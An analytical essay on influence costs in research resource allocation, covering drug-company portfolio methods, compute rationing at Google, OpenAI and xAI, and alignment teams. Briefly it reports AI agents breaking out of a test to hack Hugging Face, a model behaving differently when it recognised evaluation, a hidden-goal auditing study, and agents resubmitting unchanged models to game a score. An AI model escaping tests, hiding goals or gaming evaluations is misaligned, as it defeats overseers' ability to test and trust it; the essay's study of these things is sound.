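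If participants had divided the money in proportion to the projects' scores, most projects would have received between $20 and $30. The actual amounts varied much more, and a project's rank changed in about 45% of cases. Participants gave less to projects with very uneven scores than to those that were reasonably good at everything. For example, a project that scored 5 for transformational potential and 1 for timing received $9.50 less than expected from its overall score, or 38% of the $25 that an average project received.

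The participants therefore favoured safer ideas, even though the organizers had asked for radical ones. They also gave slightly higher scores to projects that included someone from their own division. People who considered themselves experts in a project's field gave it between $4.70 and $7.70 more than its scores predicted. They might have recognized value that others missed, or they might have wanted more money for their field.

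These results concern imaginary money, and the panel that awarded the real money may have been bolder. Three of its four winners were among the audience's top four. The fourth winner ranked ninth in the audience's overall scores but third for transformational potential.

Nobody at the presentations could judge which ideas would eventually work, and the scores were little help. The twelve projects' averages ranged only from 3.3 to 4.0, and individual participants disagreed widely about the same project. Krieger and Nanda had no information on later outcomes for winners or losers. The preference for balanced projects may have led the company to reject good ideas, or it may have been sensible, because the winners had only 18 months to produce a prototype and a project with a poor score for timing was unlikely to manage that.

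If research units learn that this kind of contest rewards balanced proposals, they will have a reason to submit them. Rival teams' projects could then become more alike, making a second team less valuable. Criscuolo and colleagues advise scoring projects separately before a meeting, but this would not fully stop projects from becoming more alike, because Krieger and Nanda's participants had done so and still changed their rankings when they divided the money.

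### Several plans for each project

*How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998) describes how SmithKline Beecham, a drug company that later merged into GSK, relied largely on project champions for information when allocating resources, even though the champions were competing with one another for those resources. In 1993 the company began experimenting with other ways to decide, trying to make the competition less political.

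According to a summary by R&D Today, the website of a research-management association, each team had to prepare four plans. One continued the project unchanged, another asked for more money to expand it or speed it up, and a third reduced its scope. The fourth, "minimal" plan closed the project but preserved as much as possible of what the team had learned, so each team had to plan for closure before anyone threatened it.

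Here is how the four plans might look for the two Crohn's drugs, with invented costs and expected values in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Pill: cost | Pill: value | Antibody: cost | Antibody: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and save the results | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Reduce | 10 | 30 | 12 | 25 |
| Continue as planned | 25 | 42 | 25 | 55 |
| Expand | 40 | 50 | 35 | 72 |

Suppose the board has $35 million. If each group presents only its current plan, the board can afford just one and will choose the antibody, for a gain of $30 million after costs. If each group presents all four of its plans, the board can continue the antibody and also fund the reduced version of the pill, for a combined gain of $50 million.

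The groups still write the plans, so the pill's supporters could understate the value of the reduced plan to pressure the board into funding the full one. In this example the bluff would fail, because if they claimed the reduced plan was worth only $11 million, the board would do better to expand the antibody project and give the pill nothing. The bluff might work if the competing project were weaker.

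SmithKline Beecham also separated the debate about a project's value from the decision to fund it. Consultants and colleagues from inside and outside each project helped compile the same kinds of information for every project. They used decision trees, which multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, to produce an upper and a lower estimate of each project's value. The selection panel debated these estimates until everyone was satisfied. An independent group inside the company then assembled a portfolio and presented it to the panel, which could discuss the combination of projects without reopening the valuations.

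*Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, an HSTalks talk about the case, gives an example of how this changed the discussion. A project leader who lost funding might complain that the company was giving up $10 million in value. The decision-makers could agree, and point to another project where the same money would produce $15 million. This answer is persuasive only if both sides trust the two figures, so the open debate about valuations had to come first.

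R&D Today, citing Sharpe and Keelin, reports that participants accepted the process as fair and that the new portfolio "projected a 3-fold improvement in return on assets". The improvement was a forecast based on the process's own valuations, and drugs take many years to reach the market. If project teams had exaggerated the value of their expansion plans, the forecast gain would also have been too large. Better evidence would come from comparing the drugs' later results with the forecasts, or with the results of similar projects that the company had chosen in the old way.

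The method also takes time. Every team writes four plans, colleagues outside the project check the information, and a panel debates the estimates. Much of this effort is itself an influence cost. The effort is easier to justify for a $60 million trial than for a small experiment that a team could finish before the panel completed its review.

### Autonomous units at GSK and central control at Wyeth

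In the early 2000s, GSK gave its research units more authority and encouraged them to behave like entrepreneurs. It rewarded units for advancing their own drugs, so a unit could compete for recognition and money by moving more drugs forward than the others. Pink Sheet's *GSK R&D Initiative Sees Early Success* (2003) reports that GSK had budgeted for 13 new drugs to enter Phase II that year, compared with four to six a year at its two predecessor companies in 1999–2001. The chief executive presented this as a success, but the number would also rise if units were advancing weaker drugs. GSK kept the idea of small, independent units for years. It had 40 "biotech-like" units by 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Offers a Window Into Attempts at Biotech-like R&D* (2012).

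Wyeth did the opposite. Its headquarters decided how to commit resources and emphasized standardization and control, according to Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias's *Organizational Enablers for NPD Portfolio Selection*. Units therefore had to satisfy headquarters to win money, and shared bonuses gave them less to gain from beating one another. Wyeth later filed fewer applications for new drugs and Pfizer bought the company, whereas GSK went from two products in late-stage development to 34 drugs and vaccines eight years later. Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias warn against attributing either outcome to the reorganizations. GSK's count also has the same weakness as its Phase II target, because it includes drugs that had not yet passed their last trials.

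## Press reports of competition for computing power inside AI companies

When AI companies ration compute, they can let researchers choose the projects or have senior managers choose them, the same choice GSK and Wyeth faced. Compute is easy to move between teams, so lobbying for it should be worthwhile. The companies do not publish their internal allocations, and most of the evidence comes from journalists and the researchers who spoke to them.

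### Google Brain's market for chips

Until 2023, Google's parent company Alphabet had two large AI laboratories. Google Brain belonged to Google's research division in the United States, and its researchers pursued their own projects with little supervision. At DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, leaders directed more of the research.

*Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, describes how Google Brain rationed its chips. Each researcher received credits to spend in an internal market where the price of chips moved with demand. Anna Goldie, a former Google researcher, said some people pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation.

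Pooling computing power worked for medium-sized experiments but made very large ones hard to start. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI before co-leading Google Brain, said in Latent Space's 2024 podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work.

Colleagues might refuse to contribute their credits to a large job even when it is worth more than their separate projects. Suppose each of 20 researchers could use their own credits to produce work worth 1 to their career, while a single job using all 20 people's credits would produce work worth 40. If the project's leader gets 60% of the recognition, his share is worth 24 and the other 19 split the remaining 16, or about 0.84 each, so they do better by keeping their credits. Headquarters could assign the chips itself, or the leader could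 win the others over by giving up some of his share, although recognition for a discovery is hard to divide so precisely.

Luan thought Google would have beaten OpenAI to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, if Google had given half of its chips to Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who wanted to build much bigger models. This is easier to say now that large language models are known to work. Dividing chips evenly also protects a laboratory from leaders who back the wrong project, and it let researchers try small, unpopular ideas without asking permission. Luan had by then left Google to found a start-up, and he was explaining the success of OpenAI, where he had worked before Google.

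### Why Google merged its two laboratories

Brain and DeepMind were sibling units with overlapping charters. Brain was working on large language models, other groups in Brain and Google Research were working on models that also handle images, and DeepMind had its own versions of both. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 interview, Google's then chief scientist Jeff Dean recalled writing a one-page memo that called this arrangement stupid. He argued that Google was splitting its compute and its best people between these efforts, and he proposed a single model instead. He calls the memo the origin of Gemini, now Google's main family of AI models.

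Alphabet merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* that chief executive Sundar Pichai promised "one focused team" would speed up progress. The Next Web described the merger as uniting two camps that had developed an internal rivalry. Pichai publicly explained the merger in terms of speed and resources, so the rivalry may have mattered less to him than the duplicated work.

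Dean's argument differs from the usual complaint about duplication because Google had a limited supply of chips, so each laboratory's model took compute from the other's. A second team funded with extra money would have taken nothing from the first. Suppose one team with all the chips would have a 50% chance of building a competitive model. If two teams split the chips equally and their results were independent, each would need at least a 29% chance to give the company the same overall chance. With a correlation of 0.5, each would need at least 38%. If half the chips are far too few to train a competitive model, the company should merge the teams even if their methods are quite different.

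Dean also did not obviously gain from his proposal. Two people told Alba and Love that he was moving out of management as part of the merger, although he became chief scientist and reported directly to Pichai. But he gave his account three years later, when Gemini had done well enough that he might want credit for its origin.

A year after the merger, Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it had helped accelerate the Gemini models. This is hard to verify, because nobody can observe how fast two separate laboratories would have moved under the same pressure from ChatGPT. Pichai also expected "smarter compute allocation" after Google unified the teams that run its machine-learning infrastructure.

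### DeepMind since the merger

The merged laboratory's record since then is mixed. Nolan's (2026) article on DeepMind, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, but that Gemini 3.5 Pro then missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for giving too little priority to AI that writes code, and a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding.

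If Brain and DeepMind had stayed separate, one laboratory might have used its own chips to pursue coding while the other concentrated on chat and search. The merger may have cost the company that chance, but the reports don't establish this. Both laboratories answered to the same parent company and might both have neglected coding anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead in coding, and as far as these reports show, neither was running rival laboratories like Brain and DeepMind.

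In August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its technology chief, took over and now reports to Pichai, who announced the change in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Dean left the company. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026) calls this a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy, and two sources said that some teams were moving from DeepMind into Google proper. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

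One of Nolan's unnamed engineers said that when something at Google underperforms, the company's usual response is a huge reorganization and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Researchers who expect this have a reason to present their work as part of the company's current priorities. SemiAnalysis's *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* likewise blamed DeepMind's decline partly on poor compute allocation. This was the opinion of outside analysts who could not fully see how the company allocated its compute.

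### How Google researchers get compute now

The merger ended the rivalry between two laboratories, but researchers still compete for chips within the merged one. They also compete with Google's search business and its cloud customers. The cloud business had a contract backlog of more than $460 billion when the Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's report. Google said it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities, including long-term research.

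Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said the company still had a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrank whenever Google was training a large model. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and the interruption led some people to abandon their work, regardless of its results so far. Such a pause can stop good projects as well as bad ones, which is a different failure from keeping weak projects alive.

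According to Dai, researchers who wanted more compute often turned to short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders found those requests easier to justify. Favoring such requests could be good management, but it could also make projects more alike, just as rival drug teams might submit similar proposals if a contest rewarded low-risk ones.

Dai's own idea shows that such pressure can work without any refusal. In the summer of 2025 he noticed that Gemini could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game, and he wanted to build models that understood images better. After talking to colleagues, he concluded that he would not get enough compute and left to found a company. Even Google's own records would understate how many ideas people gave up, because a researcher who never applies for compute is never refused it.

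Researchers can also get more compute by threatening to leave. Goldie said that Google offered her more compute when she was about to found a start-up. This resembles Scharfstein and Stein's model, except that Google may well have been trying to keep a strong researcher rather than the manager of a weak division. Goldie left anyway and found about as much compute outside as Google had offered. She said that she no longer needed permission from "like 10 layers" of management.

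Dai, Goldie and most of the other former employees in Bloomberg's report had gone to start-ups. They spoke under their own names, which makes their accounts easier to check than anonymous ones. However, a founder who is hiring researchers has an interest in saying that chips are hard to get at large companies.

### Noam Shazeer's allocation

Seniority did not guarantee Shazeer compute. He had left Google to start a company, and Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for him to return and work on projects including Gemini. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article published in the Hindustan Times in October 2026. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

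The timing suggests that the cut contributed to his departure, but the report does not quote him giving it as his reason. Nolan's sources also mentioned aggressive hiring by rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to join a company before its shares went public. The Journal's report also does not identify the project that gained the compute or compare its prospects with those of Shazeer's team. If it was the better project, Google picked the winner, as Stein's headquarters is supposed to do, but lost a researcher it had paid a great deal to bring back.

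People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes bypassed the formal process and moved compute to projects he considered important. Brin might know things that aren't considered in the formal process. But if researchers learn that a conversation with him can change their allocation, they have a reason to spend time seeking one, and anyone without access to him is at a disadvantage. Hassabis had access to almost everyone at Google, and he too expressed frustration about how little compute went to long-term research, according to people familiar with the matter.

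### Applying for credits at OpenAI

At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, helps decide which ideas get compute. Core Memory's podcast interview with Chen, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), describes a laboratory of 500 people with about 300 internal projects for him to rank.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The report, published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, relied on ten current and former employees. Several people close to the company said that it often refused requests for computing power from researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. A small grant can be worse than a refusal, because an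 experiment that needs 100 hours on a cluster may use up a grant of 60 without answering its question.

The people working on Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image models, felt neglected. By April, OpenAI had shut down video generation, as Kantrowitz noted in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Brockman about the company's growing emphasis on text models. The earlier shortages of computing power were therefore consistent with a strategy that management was willing to defend in public, though this does not show that the strategy was right.

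Chen rejected the Financial Times' account. He said long-term, foundational research still received "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. His statement and the complaints could both be true, because a ten-year programme to improve language models is long-term research but does not support researchers who want to replace those models. Chen gave no breakdown of how much compute went to other approaches.

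### Politics or scientific judgement

The best-documented dispute is between Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned earlier. People close to him told the Financial Times that leaders had rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the disagreement ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

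People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki's reasons were scientific. He disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and considered OpenAI's existing language-model architecture more promising. If so, he was doing his job as chief scientist by directing scarce compute to the work he thought had better prospects.

But OpenAI's leaders may have been biased against an alternative, because the company had already built its products, its reputation and their careers on the existing architecture. A former senior employee said that researchers outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens. Still, a researcher whose idea is simply worse would probably feel the same way, and Pachocki could have been both attached to the existing approach and correct about it.

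The number of refused projects does not show how well a company allocates its compute. If OpenAI had 300 projects and enough compute to run 60 of them properly, it would turn down the other 240 even if it ranked every project perfectly. The allocation is poor if some refused projects were better than approved ones, but this is hard to check because a project that never gets its compute usually produces no result to compare.

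The exceptions are projects that continue elsewhere. If Tworek succeeds with continual learning at another organization, his success alone will be weak evidence that OpenAI made a mistake, though people will probably cite it as proof. Researchers who leave to pursue a rejected idea tend to be unusually confident and able to raise money, so their projects are not representative of all refused projects. A project can also succeed even if it was a bad bet at the time. If Tworek fails, it might be because he lacked the compute that OpenAI could have provided.

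Details of how OpenAI made the decision would be more useful evidence. The scientific reading would be more convincing if Pachocki had set a test that continual learning had to pass and had applied an equally hard test to work on the existing architecture. If researchers close to the leadership received compute for ideas with similar early results, that would make the political reading more convincing. The Financial Times' report contains neither detail.

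The report also links other departures to the change in strategy, but they reveal less about compute because the reported complaints were not about refused requests for chips. Two people said Andrea Vallone, who worked on model policy, had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research.

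These accounts describe departures, refusals and an interrupted quarter of research, but none measures what the companies lost, which would require estimating how many useful results a different allocation would have produced. The accounts may also overrepresent dissatisfied employees, because those content with their compute had little reason to talk to journalists.

### Published rules and weekly explanations

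Some organizations reveal more about how they ration compute. In October 2026 the infrastructure team at Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, published *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, which describes the software that assigns its GPUs, the chips most AI research runs on. Projects receive time budgets and fair shares, and the scheduler can make jobs take turns on the same chips. These rules leave less to argue about once the budgets are set, although people can still lobby over their size. A research institute can also publish its rules more easily than a company whose allocations might reveal its next product.

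SpaceX's AI division, which includes Elon Musk's company xAI, seems to rely more on personal scrutiny. According to a New York Times investigation of November 2026, relayed in TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete*, Musk began demanding that selected engineers explain each week what they were doing and how much compute they used. He threatened to dismiss anyone who wasted GPUs. These explanations may catch waste, but the time engineers spend on them is also an influence cost.

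The SpaceX case also suggests that a shortage of chips is not the only reason researchers have to compete for them. Internal documents reportedly showed that xAI had used less than half the capacity of its main data centre in the previous year. SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Musk reportedly put revenue per GPU ahead of scores on AI tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. A research team there has to show that its work is worth more than the rent, even when no other team in the company wants the same chips. In November the company disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator.

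### The compute promised to Superalignment

The best-known dispute over compute for safety research began in July 2023, when OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways to control future AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the commitment. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his complaint is stronger evidence than an anonymous account of an internal refusal because he made it under his own name and it concerned a promise that OpenAI had published.

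The promise of 20% was ambiguous. It referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company's total was growing quickly. If the total tripled, the same amount of compute would be less than 7% of it. The promise also set no amount for the team's first year. A team expecting a fifth of the company's chips and an executive planning a gradual increase could both have thought they were reading the promise correctly.

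A fixed allocation, one of Milgrom and Roberts' remedies for lobbying, works only if headquarters keeps to it when something more urgent comes up. The Superalignment team had no published schedule it could cite. Google's researchers learned in 2024 that a large training run could interrupt work they had already started.

OpenAI later disbanded other teams concerned with safety. Chief executive Sam Altman explained why safety researchers had left by saying that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, according to a New Yorker profile summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* (2026). His explanation suggests a disagreement about the work itself, which more compute might not have settled.

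The company has since used compute for safety in another way. After its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the earlier 20% is a coincidence. Chen later said that training runs were now monitored, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. Monitoring checks what current models are doing, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to develop methods for models that did not exist yet. A team doing that kind of research cannot cite a recent accident to justify its request for chips.

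In the Superalignment dispute, safety research competed with OpenAI's other work, and none of these reports describes two alignment teams competing with each other for compute. But if OpenAI had kept its promise, alignment research would have had its own pool of chips, which someone would have had to divide among researchers who disagreed about which methods were worth pursuing.

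## What published alignment work shows about parallel teams and abandoned projects

No published study or first-hand account appears to describe two alignment teams competing inside one organization. This is only weak evidence that such rivalry is rare, because employees seldom write publicly about disputes with colleagues, and a team that had withheld a result from another team would be unlikely to mention it in a paper. Published alignment work provides some indirect evidence, including an exercise in which several teams investigated the same model and a case in which a team cut back its own line of research.

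### First-hand accounts from safety teams

DeepMind used to have separate Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams. According to a Google DeepMind hiring notice, its AGI Safety & Alignment Team evolved out of these two. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The names suggest that the two teams' charters overlapped, but companies also combine teams for reasons unrelated to rivalry.

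Rohin Shah, who heads the current team, described a different obstacle in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025. Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, responding quickly and speaking several languages. A change that improves safety can interfere with any of the others, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Shah said his team had plenty of ideas and needed more people to get the obvious ones into the product.

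Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that large companies are "not efficient markets internally". Good safety ideas may go unused because it is nobody's job to look for them. He recommends finding colleagues who want the same technique for other reasons and building a coalition with them. This takes time away from research, so it is partly an influence cost, but it can also improve the work. For example, the people who decide what goes into a model want to know whether a safety filter blocks harmless requests, and he said academic papers often don't check this.

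Both men were describing how to persuade the rest of the company, not how to beat another alignment team.

### Several teams looking for one hidden goal

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their co-authors published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. As Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* summarizes it, researchers gave a model a hidden goal through extra training, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Several teams investigated the model separately, then pooled their findings.

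The repetition was useful because the exercise tested ways of investigating a model. If only one team had tried, its success could have been luck. When several teams study the same model, the organization can see which methods work.

The organizers also knew the answer, so they could check each team's conclusion without relying on the team's own account, and lobbying would have gained a team little. If a team found nothing, the organizers knew it had missed the planted goal. With an ordinary model, a team that finds nothing wrong can't tell whether its method failed or there was nothing to find, much as Pfizer's teams could not interpret some of their failed Phase II trials.

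Working separately before sharing also reduced the risk that one team's early guess would draw the others into the same approach. Headquarters could likewise keep two research units apart for a fixed period and then require both to disclose everything. However, units competing for next year's budget would have more reason to hold something back than participants in an exercise.

Later comparisons changed what the exercise seemed to show about methods. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. But Sam Marks, first author of the auditing paper, noted that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had also worked well in the exercise. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than he and his colleagues had realized. A team defending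 its interpretability budget would have had a reason not to compare the two methods.

The exercise can't show how well the same teams would find a goal nobody had planted. Organizers can hide only the kinds of goals they think of, and a goal that arises by accident during training might be harder to recognize.

### Testing a favoured method against a simple one

Many interpretability researchers, including Nanda's team at DeepMind, had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard for people to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary that may have more than 100,000 entries. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize, such as violence or a question mark.

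Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare these features with, so researchers had judged autoencoders largely by how accurately they reproduced the original activations and how few features they needed. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from DeepMind's team tested the method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests even when users disguise them.

The simple alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request by the total. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained both kinds on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises that had not appeared in training. Some harmless requests looked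 harmful, such as those that only asked the model to repeat a dangerous sentence in capital letters.

The results went against the autoencoders:

- The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests.
- A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not classify even the training examples well.
- Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.
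- Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some relevant information.

The autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so one of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to be a question mark detector. Smith and colleagues removed such clues before the final comparison. Their removal also helped the linear probe, so the results slightly understate how useful the autoencoders were.

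### Why the team cut back

After these tests, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It planned instead to compare different versions of a model, interpret model organisms of deception, and study models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues did not rule out returning to autoencoders if someone made significant progress on the method's main problems or if the team found an especially promising direction.

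They said their own experiment alone would not have justified the change, and pointed to negative results on other tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match autoencoders even where autoencoders had first looked promising. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan contributed to both studies, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

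*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising early findings repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked harder for a strong alternative to SAEs. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but comparing the method with a simple alternative made it harder for them to keep believing in it.

The decision probably also harmed the DeepMind team less than stopping a drug project can harm the group working on it. The team gave up a method but continued to exist, and its members could use their skills on the new projects. Its leader already had doubts about ambitious interpretability. *Neel Nanda*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, dates his growing pessimism to mid-2024. The researchers also got some credit for reporting a negative result, which was part of the reason LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish,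 promoted their post.

Even so, the team may have waited too long. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it says it spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and made slower progress than it could have, because it measured technical improvements instead of performance on practical tasks. It now recommends setting a time limit for open-ended exploration and then testing any insight on a practical task. The team aims for two weeks but says the best length will vary. This resembles releasing a drug project's budget in stages, but the stages are much shorter.

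The case shows that a team can publicly cut back its own line of work, but it doesn't show how often teams do so. A team that quietly drops a method, or keeps working on one it privately doubts, usually has no reason to publish a post about it.

### The argument over what the tests showed

Marks thought Smith and colleagues had tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better classifier, because a classifier that depends on a few recognizable concepts does not necessarily perform better on unfamiliar cases. In his view, the failure was therefore evidence against interpretability in general more than against autoencoders. He also criticized interpretability researchers for choosing practical tasks on which their methods were unlikely to be especially useful.

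A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful requests mattered in its own right, and that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. The team member also acknowledged that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should now be much less optimistic, though he had never thought interpretability needed to be that complete.

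Another commenter objected that the linear probe had an unfair advantage. The researchers had trained it on examples labelled with a human definition of harm, whereas an autoencoder learns concepts without labels. A model might represent harm slightly differently from the human definition, and a feature that captured the model's version could predict its behaviour well but score poorly on the researchers' labels. The commenter suggested testing whether the features could predict when the model would refuse a request.

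These objections show why headquarters may struggle to identify a weak research project even when its team reports results honestly. Researchers can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether to blame the method, the whole field or the choice of test. The same objections could be valid even if a team raised them to protect its budget.

### Sparse autoencoders since the decision

DeepMind kept working on the method. In December 2025, nine months after the team's post, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a new set of interpretability tools. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the set includes sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. Smith and colleagues had said in their post that autoencoders would remain one of the team's tools, and they had singled out as encouraging a training technique that the new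 versions use. The release is therefore consistent with the post, though to an outsider it might look like a weak project that continued after being terminated.

The evidence since then has remained mixed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's tests of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model found no misaligned behaviour at first, because the model could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers adjusted the model's activations to make it less aware of this, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best adjustment came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it.

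*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of the features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This supports the DeepMind team's complaint about its earlier measure of progress, since an autoencoder can reproduce much of the data without finding the concepts behind it. However, real models may differ from the artificial data.

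*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the team's new approach, judging interpretability by practical tasks, favours whatever beats the simple alternatives over what helps people understand models. If so, the rule that exposed a weak project could also end a good one before it produces anything useful. Drug companies face the same trade-off when they use early tests to stop projects.

### Many attempts on one score

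In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared far more parallel attempts than human teams could easily make. They used AI agents to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and sent the resulting model to a separate program for scoring.

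The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method closes. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results using the geometric mean, which favors methods that improve on every test. With two tests, a method that closes half the gap on each gets √(0.5 × 0.5), or 50%, while one that closes 90% of the gap on the first and 10% on the second gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method also had to avoid significantly damaging the model's general abilities.

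The agents could read one another's results and code on a shared forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in an experiment on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This is close to a direct measurement of what parallel teams lose by not sharing results, but each condition was run only once. In the corresponding test of the agents' literature review, the score with nothing removed was 29.4%, so the two starting scores differed by about as much as the forum seemed to contribute.

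Many of the attempts were alike. About 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used the same general training technique. Starting the five agents from different human ideas did not improve their results, although a second team is normally more useful when it could succeed where the first fails. These faults already had well-known remedies, so variety might matter more for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

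Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could keep trying. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had more time, resources and motivation to develop stronger ideas.

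Taking the best of about 150 scored methods also inflated the agents' result. Suppose every method, human or automated, had a true score of 20%, and random error had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of 150 attempts would score about 28% on average, compared with about 23% for the best of four, which is roughly the number of human ideas per fault. Some agents exploited this randomness by resubmitting unchanged models in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating. If headquarters compares a team that has tried 150 methods with one that has tried four, it should retest both teams' best methods on new data before choosing between them.

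## How the four costs would appear among competing alignment teams

No study has observed alignment teams competing within one organization, so we have to infer the signs of the four costs from economic models, experiments, drug companies and press reports. The example used here is an invented AI company with three alignment teams. One works on interpretability, one develops training methods, and one runs evaluations, which are tests for dangerous behaviour. The teams share 100 units of compute each quarter. The research leadership fixes 70 units in advance, 30 for the training team and 20 for each of the others, and divides the remaining 30 at a quarterly meeting.

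The contest model predicts that identical teams would together put up to 20 units' worth of effort into lobbying for those 30 units. Each team would receive 10 units, after giving up time and attention that it values at about 6.7 units.

The true figure could be much lower. If the teams' leaders would give up only a fifth of a unit's worth of effort for each extra unit of compute, the total would fall to 4 units' worth. A good presentation is less likely to sway leaders who understand the research, and teams that will need each other's code next quarter have a reason to compete less hard. Some of the effort, such as a fair comparison of two methods, would also be useful in itself. But a rumour that the leadership plans to close a team would raise the figure.

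An observer could notice signs of each cost, but every sign also has an innocent explanation:

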